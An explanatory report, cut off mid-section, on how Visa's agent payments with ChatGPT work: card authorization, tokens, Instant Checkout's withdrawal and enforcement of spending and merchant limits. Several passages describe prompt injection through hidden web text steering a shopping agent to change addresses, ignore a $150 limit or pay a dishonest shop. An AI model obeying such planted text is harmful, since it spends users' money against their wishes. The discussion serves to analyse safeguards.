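# Spending limits, approval steps and merchant restrictions in Visa's ChatGPT payments

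## How a card payment works, and what changes when an AI agent makes it

Visa announced on 10 June 2026 that it would work with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so that AI agents could pay with Visa cards. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user, in this case finding a product and paying for it. Visa (2026) said the purchases would run within controls "such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals". A spending limit caps how much the agent may spend, per purchase or over a period. An approval step pauses a purchase until the user confirms it. A merchant restriction limits where the agent may pay, by named shop or by type of shop.

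The first product, ChatGPT Wallet, came on 13 November 2026. OpenAI built this payment feature with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it requires the user's approval and a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

These controls are added to an ordinary card payment, and how much they can do depends on what information each party to the payment can see.

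### From the shop to the bank and back

Suppose someone uses a Visa card to buy $140 wireless headphones from an online shop, with no AI agent involved. Besides the shopper and the shop, three other parties take part. The acquirer is the bank or processing firm that handles the shop's card payments. The issuer is the bank that gave the shopper the card. Visa connects the two, but it is not a bank and, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), issues no cards and lends no money. It links nearly 14,500 financial institutions with more than 175 million merchant locations, and it processed 258 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year.

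The shop has the most information about the order, including what is in the basket, where the parcel is going and what the customer did on the site. It decides whether to accept the order, then passes the payment to its acquirer, which sends a request through Visa to the issuer.

That request is a very compact message. *ISO 8583*, by Ek, describes its format, which dates from 1987. The message opens with a code for its type (in the standard, 0100 means a request for authorization), followed by numbered fields. Field 2 holds the card number, field 4 the amount, and field 43 the merchant's name and location. The amount is usually twelve digits padded with zeros, so $140 is sent as 000000014000. *Data Elements*, a technical reference from the payment processor Galileo, also lists a code for the merchant's type of business in field 18 and the merchant's country in field 19.

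Visa's standards for merchant data leave little room for description. They allow 25 characters for the merchant's name, including spaces, and 13 for the city (Visa, 2025). For an online purchase, the city field holds a customer service number or a web or email address instead.

The issuer checks the request against the shopper's balance or credit line, looks for signs of fraud, and answers yes or no in real time. This answer, called the authorization, is separate from the shopper's approval, which is consent to the purchase. The two terms are easy to confuse because people often say that a customer "authorized" a charge.

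If the issuer approves the payment, it places a hold on the shopper's money and its reply travels back along the same route, as Worldpay describes. The shop can now ship the headphones, although no money has moved yet. The money moves later in a separate batch, typically within one to three business days, according to Stripe's *How credit card transaction processing works*. The issuer pays the acquirer $140 less a fee, the acquirer pays the shop less a further fee, and the full $140 appears on the shopper's statement.

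Timing matters for controlling spending because the issuer can stop a payment at authorization, before the shop treats the order as paid. After that, the shopper has to either get the shop to agree to a cancellation or refund, or dispute the charge.

### What the message leaves out

The authorization request normally doesn't list the items being bought. The headphone buyer's card issuer sees the $140 amount, the shop and the type of shop, and it would receive the same request for a $140 kettle from that shop.

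Visa's *Protecting legal commerce* (2022) says the company has "no visibility into what items a consumer is purchasing". Visa was then arguing against using card data to track gun sales, so it had a reason to stress how little it could see. But the core fields that Ek describes are consistent with the claim.

There are small exceptions. A shop may add an order number after its name, and an airline may add a general description such as "duty-free". The larger exception is business cards, for which merchants can send more detailed information called Level III data. Saverocity's *How much does your credit card company know about you*, an older blog post, says this includes product codes, descriptions and quantities for each line of the order. FF News reports that small-business card payments without Level III data are now charged a higher base rate, which gives merchants a financial reason to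 send it. A consumer buying headphones on a personal card should not expect any of this detail to reach the bank.

The issuer does receive the merchant category code, a four-digit number for the merchant's type of business. The acquirer assigns the code, usually based on the merchant's main line of business by sales volume. Visa's manual gives the example of a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books bring in most of its revenue, so it uses code 5942, for book stores. A customer who buys only a CD there still appears to have paid a bookshop. The issuer may learn even less about a purchase from an online marketplace, which may use a single code, 5262, for many lines of goods and put its own name in the message without the seller's.

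### Tokens and disputes

Many online payments carry a payment token, a substitute for the real card number. Visa says its tokens work only in the context for which it issued them, so a stolen token should be useless elsewhere. The same property makes it possible to attach limits to a token. More than half of the online transactions that Visa processes now use tokens. Visa also reports that fraud in 2024 was more than 35% lower on tokenized transactions than on those without tokens. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of payment that use tokens, such as those from a phone wallet that already checks a fingerprint, rather than from the tokens themselves.

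ChatGPT Wallet relies on the same idea. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, like an ordinary card. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card's details.

When a payment has gone wrong and the shop will not put it right, the cardholder can open a dispute, a formal challenge to the charge. It can end in a chargeback, which returns the money. Visa's guide for merchants (2022) groups disputes under defined conditions and lists what the merchant may have done, or failed to do, to cause each one. Merchants can respond with their own evidence. Visa also measures merchants on a ratio that combines fraud and disputes, as PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) notes. This gives a shop some reason, beyond the single sale, to avoid even the disputes it would win.

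### What an agent changes

In the headphone purchase above, one person chose the product, read the price, filled in the form and clicked the button, so they could hardly be mistaken about what they were agreeing to. The whole system implicitly relies on this.

When an AI agent does the buying, the customer may give it only a short instruction. In an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, reported for the Associated Press in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), a customer tells ChatGPT that they want wireless headphones under $150, and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it. The instruction leaves out most of what a shopper would settle while browsing. It doesn't specify a brand, whether the customer wants earbuds or headphones that cover the ear, whether the $150 includes tax and delivery, or whether a refurbished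 pair would do. It also doesn't specify which sellers the customer trusts or whether they need to be able to return the headphones. The agent has to guess each of these, and the customer may not find out what it guessed until the parcel arrives.

The purchase also looks different to the shop because the visitor is now software, and automated visitors are among the things fraud systems try to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that websites have to avoid blocking agents by accident, and that payment and risk systems have to recognize an agent's legitimate purchases. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

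When an agent makes the payment, the issuer still receives the same basic facts, including an amount and a merchant. These don't show what the customer asked for or why the agent picked one pair of headphones over another. The agent's choice is a new step between the customer's instruction and the purchase, and the traditional payment message has no field to record it.

AI agents could also buy things other than consumer goods. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents, sold as Codex, could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits that users define. Such an agent might make many small payments during one job without anyone checking them individually.

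Visa tells its shareholders that agents bring "new complexity and risk" into payments, but that it is well placed to deal with them. In a survey that Visa (2026) published in September, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

### The risks

According to Ortutay and Sweet, banks and retailers worry that when an agent does the buying, the customer could overspend, the agent could buy the wrong item, or the customer could deny having agreed to the purchase. Theft and manipulation of the agent are also concerns.

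Overspending means that the agent spends more than the user wanted (Quartz, 2026), which can happen without breaking any stated rule. The agent might pay $149 for headphones when an equally good pair costs $90, or make several reasonable purchases that together exceed what the user meant to spend in a month.

An agent can buy the wrong item by making a plain error, such as choosing the wrong size or model, or by following the instruction but missing its purpose. For example, a customer might want headphones for running, and the agent might buy a bulky studio pair for $140 that meets every stated condition. The issuer cannot detect the mistake because the amount and merchant are the same as they would have been for the right pair.

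A customer may also deny having agreed to a purchase. Some will honestly have forgotten the instruction, or thought they had asked for a recommendation and not an order. Others will want to keep the goods and get their money back. Forestell told the Associated Press that Visa will ask, as it does in any dispute, whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said both might have done their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". With an agent, much more happens between the customer and the merchant than before. Who bears the loss in such a case depends on card rules and consumer law as well as on the facts.

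Manipulation means that someone other than the user steers the agent's choice. A seller can do it with a product page that makes false claims or exploits the agent's preferences. Prompt injection is a more technical attack, which hides text in a web page or message that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It can work because the language model inside an agent receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. For example, white text on a white background, which a person can't see, might instruct the agent to choose the product on that page or change the delivery address. Researchers have run experiments on how easily shopping agents can be manipulated.

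Payment companies already face this problem with human buyers. Visa calls a payment a "scam" when the rightful cardholder makes it because someone has deceived them, and treats scams as a distinct form of fraud. When an agent makes the payment, someone can deceive the software without the cardholder knowing.

A thief can steal either the card details or access to the user's ChatGPT account. A thief who copies a real card number can try it at other shops, but tokens protect well against this because the agent and the shop never hold that number. A thief who gets into the account is harder to stop, because they can tell the agent what to buy without knowing the card number, and the token will work for them unless some further check blocks the purchase.

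A single bad purchase can involve several of these risks. Hidden text on a web page might send the agent to a dishonest shop, where it pays $140 for headphones that do not work. The customer has the wrong item because someone manipulated the agent, and may well say they never agreed to buy from that shop. The issuer sees a $140 payment, under the customer's limit, to a merchant whose category code may be ordinary.

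## September 2025 to June 2026: from Instant Checkout to Visa's announcement

Before its deal with Visa, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, which let people in the United States buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It withdrew the feature a little over five months later. Instant Checkout had tighter controls on each purchase than anything Visa promised in June 2026, and its failure had little to do with the safety of buyers' money.

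### How Instant Checkout worked

A purchase started with a shopping question, such as a request for running shoes under $100. ChatGPT answered with products from across the web, some of which had a "Buy" button. The user tapped the button, confirmed the order, delivery and payment details, and paid. OpenAI promised in its launch announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), that users would "explicitly confirm each step" before ChatGPT did anything.

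ChatGPT then sent the order to the shop, which could accept or decline it. If the shop accepted, it charged the customer through its usual payment processor and handled delivery and returns itself. The messages between ChatGPT and the shop followed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI had developed with the payment company Stripe.

Stripe issued a payment token "scoped to a specific merchant and cart total". If the user confirmed the purchase of a $140 pair of headphones, the token covered $140 at that shop. It was designed so that the shop could not charge more and a thief could not spend it elsewhere.

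In a sense, Instant Checkout had all three kinds of control. The user approved every purchase, and the token limited the amount and the merchant to what the user had just confirmed. OpenAI did not offer a monthly budget or a choice of permitted shops within which ChatGPT could buy on its own. In *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, the research firm Forrester doubted that such shopping should be called "agentic", since the software mainly assisted a person who still did the buying. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, already found it easy to imagine a later version that would buy from a single prompt without checking back.

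### Few merchants, and a 4% fee

Etsy's US sellers were the first to join Instant Checkout, and customers could buy only one item at a time. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would soon follow. Walmart joined in November 2025 with about 200,000 products, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026).

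Hardly any of the million promised Shopify merchants joined Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* gives a higher figure from Shopify for Instant Checkout, closer to 30 and rising.

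OpenAI had told merchants to expect a "small fee", which was reported in January 2026 to be 4% of each sale for Shopify merchants. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* attributes the figure to a Shopify spokesperson, via the news site The Information, and OpenAI confirmed it to Forrester. Merchants also paid Shopify's own charges, commonly 2.9% plus 30 cents. On the $140 headphones, OpenAI would get $5.60 and Shopify $4.36, together just over 7% of the price. Forrester estimated that this was still about half of Amazon's cut. Merchants could opt out, and Gemini and Copilot charged no such fee at the time, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026). It is less clear what Etsy and Walmart paid, and Forrester was still asking whether merchants outside Shopify would face the same rate.

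OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. A spokesperson said checkout was "moving to apps", meaning programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT.

### Why it failed

OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough for merchants, who would now use their own checkouts. This explanation was polite but vague, and retailers were blunter.

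The most basic problem was that few people bought anything. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI staff realized users were researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales. In a March 2026 Forrester survey of regular users of AI chatbots and similar tools in the US, UK and Canada, completing a purchase in these tools was the least common of the uses Forrester asked about.

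Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who end up buying, was about a third as high for products sold inside the chat as for those that required a click through to its own site. The two sets of products may have differed, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of the work, blamed the checkout. He said customers feared that buying items one at a time would mean five boxes when they wanted everything in one. Search Engine Land reports that he called the experience "unsatisfying".

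The feature also lacked tools that retailers depend on. In October, an executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail that it needed live stock figures, coupons, loyalty programs and store pick-up before it would be ready, but these were never added. Forrester found that ChatGPT had shown items that were out of stock and others that retailers had never meant to sell there. These complaints reflected a dispute over who controls the relationship with the customer. Marshal Cohen of the market research firm Circana pointed out that a retailer that lets ChatGPT complete the sale loses the chance to show the shopper anything else.

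Some reports put more weight on the 4% fee. Ortutay and Sweet say merchants found it too expensive, and Euronews (2026) says they "balked" at it. The fee may well explain why merchants stayed away, but it is a poor explanation for the weak sales at Etsy and Walmart, which took part, because OpenAI charged shoppers nothing and said the fee did not affect prices.

None of these accounts cites theft or purchases the user had not approved as a cause. This is only weak evidence that the controls worked, because so few people bought anything.

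With Walmart's replacement, users log in to Walmart from inside ChatGPT, combine their shopping carts and once again pay in Walmart's own system. For a few months, ChatGPT's role in shopping was mostly to recommend products.

### The announcement of 10 June 2026

Visa's announcement, by contrast, described agents that would pay almost anywhere. The two companies were already partners. In April 2025, Visa had named OpenAI among the AI developers whose systems it wanted to connect to its network, Fortune reported. Under that program, called Visa Intelligent Commerce, a user would set a budget and some preferences and let an agent shop. The June deal is part of the same program.

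Under the deal, OpenAI's agents would browse, compare products and start the purchase. Visa would supply the payment tokens, a way to identify the agent, fraud monitoring and the connection through which issuers authorize payments.

The main change from Instant Checkout was the range of merchants. Instant Checkout worked only with merchants that had joined it, whereas Ortutay and Sweet wrote that agents would now be able to buy at "potentially any merchant that accepts Visa". The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* more cautiously added "in principle". The qualification matters because some retailers ban AI agents, and accepting Visa does not commit a shop to selling to them.

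Visa's tokens were also to differ from Stripe's, which had each covered one basket at one shop. In an article on the day of the announcement, Visa (2026) described tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases". A token tied to an agent could presumably pay for many baskets at many shops, so something other than the user's latest confirmation would have to limit what the agent spends. This makes the controls in Visa's announcement more important than the limits in Instant Checkout were.

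Wider reach did not solve the problem of shoppers who look but don't buy. Rubail Birwadker, a Visa executive, told Axios that information from AI chatbots was influencing more than one in five transactions. That fits what happened with Instant Checkout, where people took the advice and shopped elsewhere. Visa's Jack Forestell said most people were comfortable using AI to find products, but that letting it buy "just requires a whole different level of trust".

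### What Visa promised, and what reporters wrote

Part of that trust was to come from the controls, and descriptions of them varied a good deal. Visa published a press release and the article about the partnership on 10 June. The table compares their wording with that of Ortutay and Sweet's Associated Press story, which many other outlets used, and with Axios, Digital Commerce 360 and Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers*. All six mention some limit on spending, so the table leaves that out.

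| Text | On approval | On merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, press release | "required approvals" | "merchant categories" |
| Visa, article | "required approval thresholds"; "approval requirements" | "merchant category restrictions" |
| Ortutay and Sweet | "required approval steps" | "approved merchants"; "potentially any merchant that accepts Visa" |
| Axios | "approval requirements" | "merchant restrictions" |
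| Digital Commerce 360 | "when a human user must approve the payment" | "which types of merchants it can shop at" |
| Global News | "mandatory approval procedures" | "approved retailers" only |

Visa's own texts describe settings that a user can choose, and they contain no list of shops. Visa does not promise in them that ChatGPT will ask before every purchase or pay only at vetted shops, though someone who read only Global News would expect both.

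Visa's press release is worded more loosely than its article. It said payments would run within controls "such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals". The words "such as" and "or" make these three controls examples, so a product with spending limits but no approval step would still fit the description. The article is clearer about who sets the controls, referring to "guardrails that the consumer or business sets" and later to "user-defined permission controls". Axios and Digital Commerce 360 understood it that way and reported that users would set the controls.

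The word "required" probably caused some of the confusion over approval. "Required approvals" can mean either that Visa insists on approval for every purchase or that a purchase needs approval where the user has asked for it. The article's phrase "approval thresholds" favors the second reading, because a threshold separates purchases that need approval from those that don't. If a user set the threshold at $50, the agent would have to ask before buying the $140 headphones but could reorder $12 of paper towels on its own. The paper towels would be a delegated purchase, one that the agent completes under rules the user set earlier, with no approval at the time. Quartz's report is consistent with this reading, as it describes users requiring sign-off "before certain purchases".

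A cautious user could presumably set the threshold at zero and approve each purchase. For users who never open the settings page, protection depends on the default threshold, and neither of Visa's texts gives one.

The Associated Press story uses two phrases about merchants that look contradictory but could both be true. "Any merchant that accepts Visa" may describe how far the network reaches, and "approved merchants" a rule that narrows it. It is unclear from the story who approves the merchants. If users do, agents could eventually buy from any shop that some user allows. If OpenAI or Visa does, agents can buy only from shops on the companies' list. Euronews wrote "a list of approved merchants", which sounds more like a list the companies choose.

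At the same event, Visa announced an Agentic Directory, which Digital Commerce 360 describes as a registry of agents and merchants that Visa has verified. The talk of approved merchants may have come from this directory, but Visa's two texts on the OpenAI deal do not mention it or limit ChatGPT to the merchants in it.

Visa refers to merchant categories, which are much broader than a list of named shops. A user who allows only electronics shops has allowed all of them, including one that opened last week to sell headphones that don't work. A list of named shops would exclude that seller unless somebody had added it. How well the June plan would protect a buyer from a dishonest shop therefore depends on which kind of restriction Visa meant, and its wording suggests the weaker kind.

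### What the companies had not decided

Some of this vagueness reflected the state of the project. Visa and OpenAI did not say when the integration would fully launch, which merchants would take part or what the checkout would look like, according to Digital Commerce 360. Axios reported that the companies did not yet know exactly what users would see. Birwadker's best guess was that it would be something like paying with Apple Pay or Shop Pay, which store a customer's card and let them pay with a tap or two.

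The companies also did not disclose the financial terms between them or any fees for merchants or customers, a notable omission after the complaints about Instant Checkout's 4% fee. After the announcement, eWeek's *Visa, OpenAI Partnership Could Let ChatGPT Agents Shop for Users* raised further questions about fraud and the privacy of financial data.

Visa's press release describes the service entirely in the future tense, and ChatGPT Wallet was still five months away, but several reports treated the feature as finished. The Global News headline describes ChatGPT as able to shop and pay "now", and Ortutay and Sweet wrote that Visa had "embedded its payment network inside of ChatGPT".

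The best guide to Visa's thinking on approval in June is a forecast Forestell gave the Associated Press. Visa expected that most transactions would keep a person involved at first, with the agent notifying the user to approve the purchase. This was a prediction about how people would use the service, and it allowed for some purchases that nobody approves at the time. Forestell expected such purchases to become more common, and imagined an agent that offers to stop asking after many approvals.

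The headline over that story described agents paying "without human approval", while Global News reported that approval was mandatory. Forestell's forecast fell between the two. Early users would mostly approve their purchases, either because they wanted to or because the first version was designed cautiously, and some would later choose not to.

### Coding agents that buy their own supplies

Asking for approval each time would make little sense for some of the uses Visa had in mind. The press release said the companies would "explore" business applications, including tools for software developers built on Codex. Visa wrote in its article about building payment functions into these tools, along with signals that identify a trusted agent. It also hoped to automate procurement, invoicing and the matching of payments to a company's records.

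According to Axios, a coding agent could pay for access to an API, which lets one program use another company's service, or for more inference, the computing work of running an AI model. If it ran short of either during a job, it could buy more and keep working while the developer slept.

Visa gave no date for these intentions. Mastercard was moving in the same direction. That same week it introduced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for agents that buy from one another, potentially continuously and in smaller amounts than most payments today, Digital Commerce 360 reported.

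With nobody approving the individual payments, the spending limit is the main safeguard, but Visa's two texts don't specify whether it would apply to each purchase or to a total over time. If a coding agent got stuck in a loop overnight and tried to buy 300 small batches of computing at 20 cents each, a limit of $5 per purchase would allow all $60 of spending, while a limit of $20 per day would stop the agent after the hundredth purchase.

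## How spending limits and merchant restrictions can be enforced

A shopper's spending limit, like a daily limit on a coding agent, is reliable only if something other than the agent enforces it. If "spend no more than $150" is only an instruction in the text that ChatGPT reads, hidden text on a web page might lead the agent to disregard it. Ordinary software at Visa or the bank can instead compare the spending with the limit, and nothing on a web page can change the result.

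Visa says it enforces the spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval requirements that users set. Its developer documents for Visa Intelligent Commerce, the program behind the OpenAI deal, partly explain how. OpenAI's version may work differently, because the documents are written for any AI company that wants to join, and one page still describes the service as in development.

### From a card to a token

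An AI company needs Visa's approval before its agent can pay with anyone's card. Visa gives the company an identifying number for requesting tokens, registers the key its agent uses to sign messages, and has the company work with test data before it uses real cards. A company can also go through an intermediary, which holds one number for many agents and identifies the agent in each request to Visa. Visa recommends working with it directly for "a single branded agent". That seems to describe ChatGPT, but the documents don't cover OpenAI's arrangement.

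The user then adds a card, and the issuer helps check whether the user is the cardholder. The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, sets out the steps for a pilot version of the service. A new card stays pending until the user has proved their identity. The issuer can accept the user's phone or computer straight away, or first require a one-time code sent by text message or email. The user also sets up a passkey, a digital key on the device that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. On later purchases with the same card and device, the passkey can replace another identity check by the issuer.

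Visa now issues a payment token for that agent and says the token works only when that agent is buying on the user's behalf. In *Visa VIC vs UCP*, Karkusha examined the code of a sample agent Visa published and found that its tokens are labeled AI_AGENT, while ordinary online shopping uses E_COMMERCE. The separate label would let Visa and issuers apply different fraud rules to agents. Karkusha builds software for a rival system and criticizes much of Visa's design, but rates its protection of card details as the best in the field.

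The token restricts which software can pay, while the limits on what it buys come from the user's instruction.

### Recording the instruction

In Jack Forestell's example, a customer asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. In Cybersource's version, the agent turns this request into a short instruction. It must contain a maximum amount (which Cybersource calls a "decline threshold"), a description of the purchase and an expiry time. The agent can add a quantity, a preferred merchant and the customer's own words. The customer confirms the instruction with an identity check, and the agent then sends it.

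Visa accepts an encrypted instruction of up to 512,000 bytes, while the authorization request that reaches the issuing bank has 25 characters for the merchant's name. Visa could therefore hold much more detail about what the customer wanted than the bank has had.

The identity check shows that someone who could unlock the customer's device was present, but not that the agent understood them. If the customer said "for running" and the agent left this out of the description, the record is wrong from the start. Cybersource's guide also doesn't specify how much of the record the agent has to show the customer before the check.

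The guide also requires the agent to report how and when it verified the customer, but the field for the proof that the passkey produces is optional, which is slightly worrying. The field may be optional only because Cybersource allows other kinds of check. But if an AI company could leave the proof out, Visa would be relying on the company's word that the customer had agreed. The same fields apply when the customer changes an instruction, for example by raising the maximum to $200.

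Visa's partners also differ on when the customer confirms. In Cybersource's sequence, the customer confirms the "under $150" limit before the agent searches and lists options. Juspay, a payment processor that also connects agents to Visa, has the user choose the product and then pass the passkey check before it sets up the instruction. Similarly, in Visa's own illustration, a cardholder called Julie picks a pair of shoes and confirms with her passkey when the agent offers to buy them.

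An instruction given before the search sets an independent limit on what the agent may choose, but one created after the choice can copy the chosen product's price. If the agent has picked a $190 pair and the customer taps "confirm" without looking closely, the instruction will be for $190 and the purchase will pass every later check against it. ChatGPT Wallet seems closer to Juspay's sequence because it asks for approval of each finished order.

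### Matching the payment to the instruction

Once the agent has found a $149 pair, it asks Visa for payment credentials (a token number and a one-time security code) for that amount at that merchant. Under Cybersource's rules, the request must include the total, the currency, and the merchant's name, country and web address. A list of the items and a breakdown of shipping and tax are optional.

OpenAI's software would presumably make the first check, by comparing the price with the limit before it sends Visa a request. Visa then verifies the agent's signature, to confirm that the request comes from an agent it has registered, and compares the request with the instruction the customer confirmed. If the instruction sets a maximum of $150 and the agent asks for $190, Visa can refuse before the shop receives any way to charge the card.

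If everything matches, the agent passes the credentials to the shop, either by filling in the ordinary checkout form or through a direct connection between the two companies' software. The shop sends them to its acquirer, as it would for any other card payment. Because the authorization request travels through Visa's network, Visa can compare it with what the agent asked for. If a shop received credentials for $149 and tried to charge $169, the amounts would not match.

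Visa doesn't explain whether it would then refuse the payment itself or leave the decision to the issuer. It also doesn't say how it would treat small differences, such as a few dollars of sales tax added at the last step. For company cards, Visa offers one rule that requires an exact amount and another that allows a range. Agents will probably need a similar range, since a system that rejects every order with a rounding difference would be annoying to use.

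Checking the merchant is harder than checking the amount because the agent identifies the shop by its name and web address, while the acquirer's message uses its official business name and an identification number. For example, a shop whose website is called Best Headphones might appear in the payment message under its parent company's name. Visa lists a way to link the two sets of identifiers among what "must be available", which suggests that it was still missing when Visa wrote the page.

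Without that link, some attacks could get through. For example, an agent hijacked by hidden text could tell Visa that it is paying $149 to a well-known electronics chain, then enter the credentials on a dishonest shop's checkout page. Because the amount would match at every step, only a reliable comparison of the merchants would reveal the switch.

The issuer still makes the final decision to approve or decline a payment. In June 2026 Visa (2026) said it was adding data to its tokens to show the type of transaction, where the token is being used, who is paying and how trustworthy the token's past use has been. This should help issuers recognize purchases made by an agent, but Visa's description doesn't mention the customer's instruction. Issuers were also new to such payments. As recently as April, Visa (2026) was launching a program in Asia Pacific for banks to test whether they could handle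 them.

After the sale, the agent reports the result to Visa. The report comes too late to stop the payment, but it records the amount and the merchant alongside the original instruction.

### How a shop recognizes a genuine agent

Shops also need to check that an agent is genuine, because many of them block automated visitors and any program can claim to be ChatGPT. Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose in October 2025 with the web infrastructure company Cloudflare and others. The agent creates a digital signature with a private key that it never shares, and a registry publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

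When the agent opens a page or tries to pay, it attaches a signature to its request. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the signature covers the shop's website, the exact page, and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop rebuilds the text the agent should have signed and checks the signature against the public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes this check as the merchant's main task. The check fails if someone altered the request on the way.

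The protocol also has to guard against a thief who copies a valid request and sends it again. In an example from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, each signature expires after an hour and contains a nonce, a random sequence that the agent uses only once. The shop can reject a copy sent after that hour because the signature has expired. If it keeps a list of the nonces it has seen, it can also reject a copy sent within the hour.

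Most shops won't want to build these checks themselves. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the companies that deliver a shop's web pages, such as Cloudflare, can check agents against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa's Rubail Birwadker called this "no-code functionality", although VentureBeat noted that some merchants may have to connect to Visa's developer system.

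If the customer consents, the agent can also pass on an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the shop already has on file. Retailers had complained that Instant Checkout had no loyalty programs, so this may matter to them as much as security.

Visa claims that the signature shows a shop both that the agent is legitimate and that it has the user's permission to act. The first claim is well founded, but the second depends on how the agent behaves, because a genuine agent that has followed a malicious instruction still holds its key and produces valid signatures. The protocol protects shops from impostors but does much less for a customer whose genuine agent misbehaves, and it gives that customer no information about whether the shop is honest.

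### Agent Score and the Agentic Directory

Visa announced two more tools on the same day as the OpenAI deal. The subheading of its press release calls them "Agent Scoring" and an "Agentic Registry", but the body text calls them Agent Score and the Agentic Directory.

Visa built Agent Score with a company called New Generation so that merchants can test whether an AI agent can navigate their websites, understand them and complete a task. A shop might score badly because its size menu works only with a mouse. The tool could help with the kind of practical problems that Instant Checkout ran into, but a high score is no evidence that a merchant is honest, because a fraudulent shop with a simple, tidy website could also score well.

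The Agentic Directory, Visa's list of agents and merchants it has verified, is more relevant to a buyer's safety. Visa's release doesn't explain what a merchant has to prove to be listed, how quickly Visa would remove a merchant after complaints, or whether the directory is the same database as the registry that holds agents' keys. If OpenAI allowed its agents to pay only merchants in the directory, that would exclude many fraudulent sellers, but also every honest shop that hadn't applied yet.

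### What a $150 limit counts

Even if all these checks work, the result depends on what the limit measures. The table applies two possible limits to Forestell's headphones. Each row starts a new month with no earlier spending.

| What the agent buys | $150 limit per purchase | $300 limit per month |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at $149, free shipping | Passes | Passes |
| One pair at $149 plus $12 shipping | Fails if the limit covers the $161 total | Passes |
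| Three pairs at $140, in separate orders | All three pass | The third fails, at $420 |
| The wrong pair, at $120 | Passes | Passes |

People who say "under $150" may well mean the price on the product page and be happy to pay another $12 for shipping. That limit would be hard for the payment system to apply, because the issuer receives a single figure of $161 and can't tell how much of it is shipping. Visa might receive a breakdown, but only if the agent sends one. The total is the only figure that Cybersource always requires, so the check would most likely use that. The customer could then have an order refused for headphones they thought were within budget, and would have to raise the limit or accept another pair.

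The three $140 orders raise a different problem. Checking a per-purchase limit takes one comparison and no record of earlier purchases, but a monthly limit requires somebody to keep a running total and decide matters such as whether returning a pair frees up $140 of the budget.

Visa already has tools for enforcing spending limits and merchant restrictions on company cards. A company can cap each purchase, the total over a day, week or month, or both. It can also limit the number of payments in a period, request an alert when spending reaches a certain amount, or set a budget for one type of merchant, such as $1,000 a month for airlines and hotels. These are examples of what card controls can do, but they don't appear in Visa's documents for agents.

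The instruction in Cybersource's guide has a maximum and an expiry time, but no field for what the agent has already spent. The guide doesn't specify whether the $150 maximum applies to each request for credentials or to all of them combined. If it applies to each, an agent with a software fault could buy three pairs of headphones on one instruction before it expires. Karkusha thinks the design would suit a budget such as $500 a month for office supplies, but also found that the sample agent needs a passkey check for every purchase. With that check, the customer would at least notice a second request for headphones on their phone.

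Some companies evidently prefer to track usage themselves. In a specification by Nevermined, which makes payment software for AI agents, an intermediary counts how many times an agent has used each instruction and stops it at a set number. Visa confirms that the token and the instruction are valid. The intermediary's count could be an extra precaution, or Visa may not keep such a count itself.

What the total includes also depends on who keeps it. An issuer can add up everything on its own card, but has to separate the agent's purchases from the customer's. Visa can add up payments on Visa cards, but if a customer has also given ChatGPT a Mastercard and set a $300 limit on each card, the agent could spend $600. Only OpenAI can see what its agent spends across all of a user's cards, so OpenAI would probably have to enforce a monthly budget that covers them all.

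Relying on OpenAI to track the spending total means trusting the company whose agent the budget is supposed to restrain. This is less of a problem if OpenAI keeps the total in ordinary software that the language model can't alter. An independent limit at Visa or the bank would still be useful in case OpenAI's count fails.

### Named shops, categories and marketplaces

Merchant restrictions need a similar choice. Visa's controls for company cards include lists of named merchants, matched by the identification number in the payment message, and rules based on merchant category codes. A company can block a range of codes or allow only certain ones. One ready-made rule blocks all electronics shops, so it would also block the headphone purchase.

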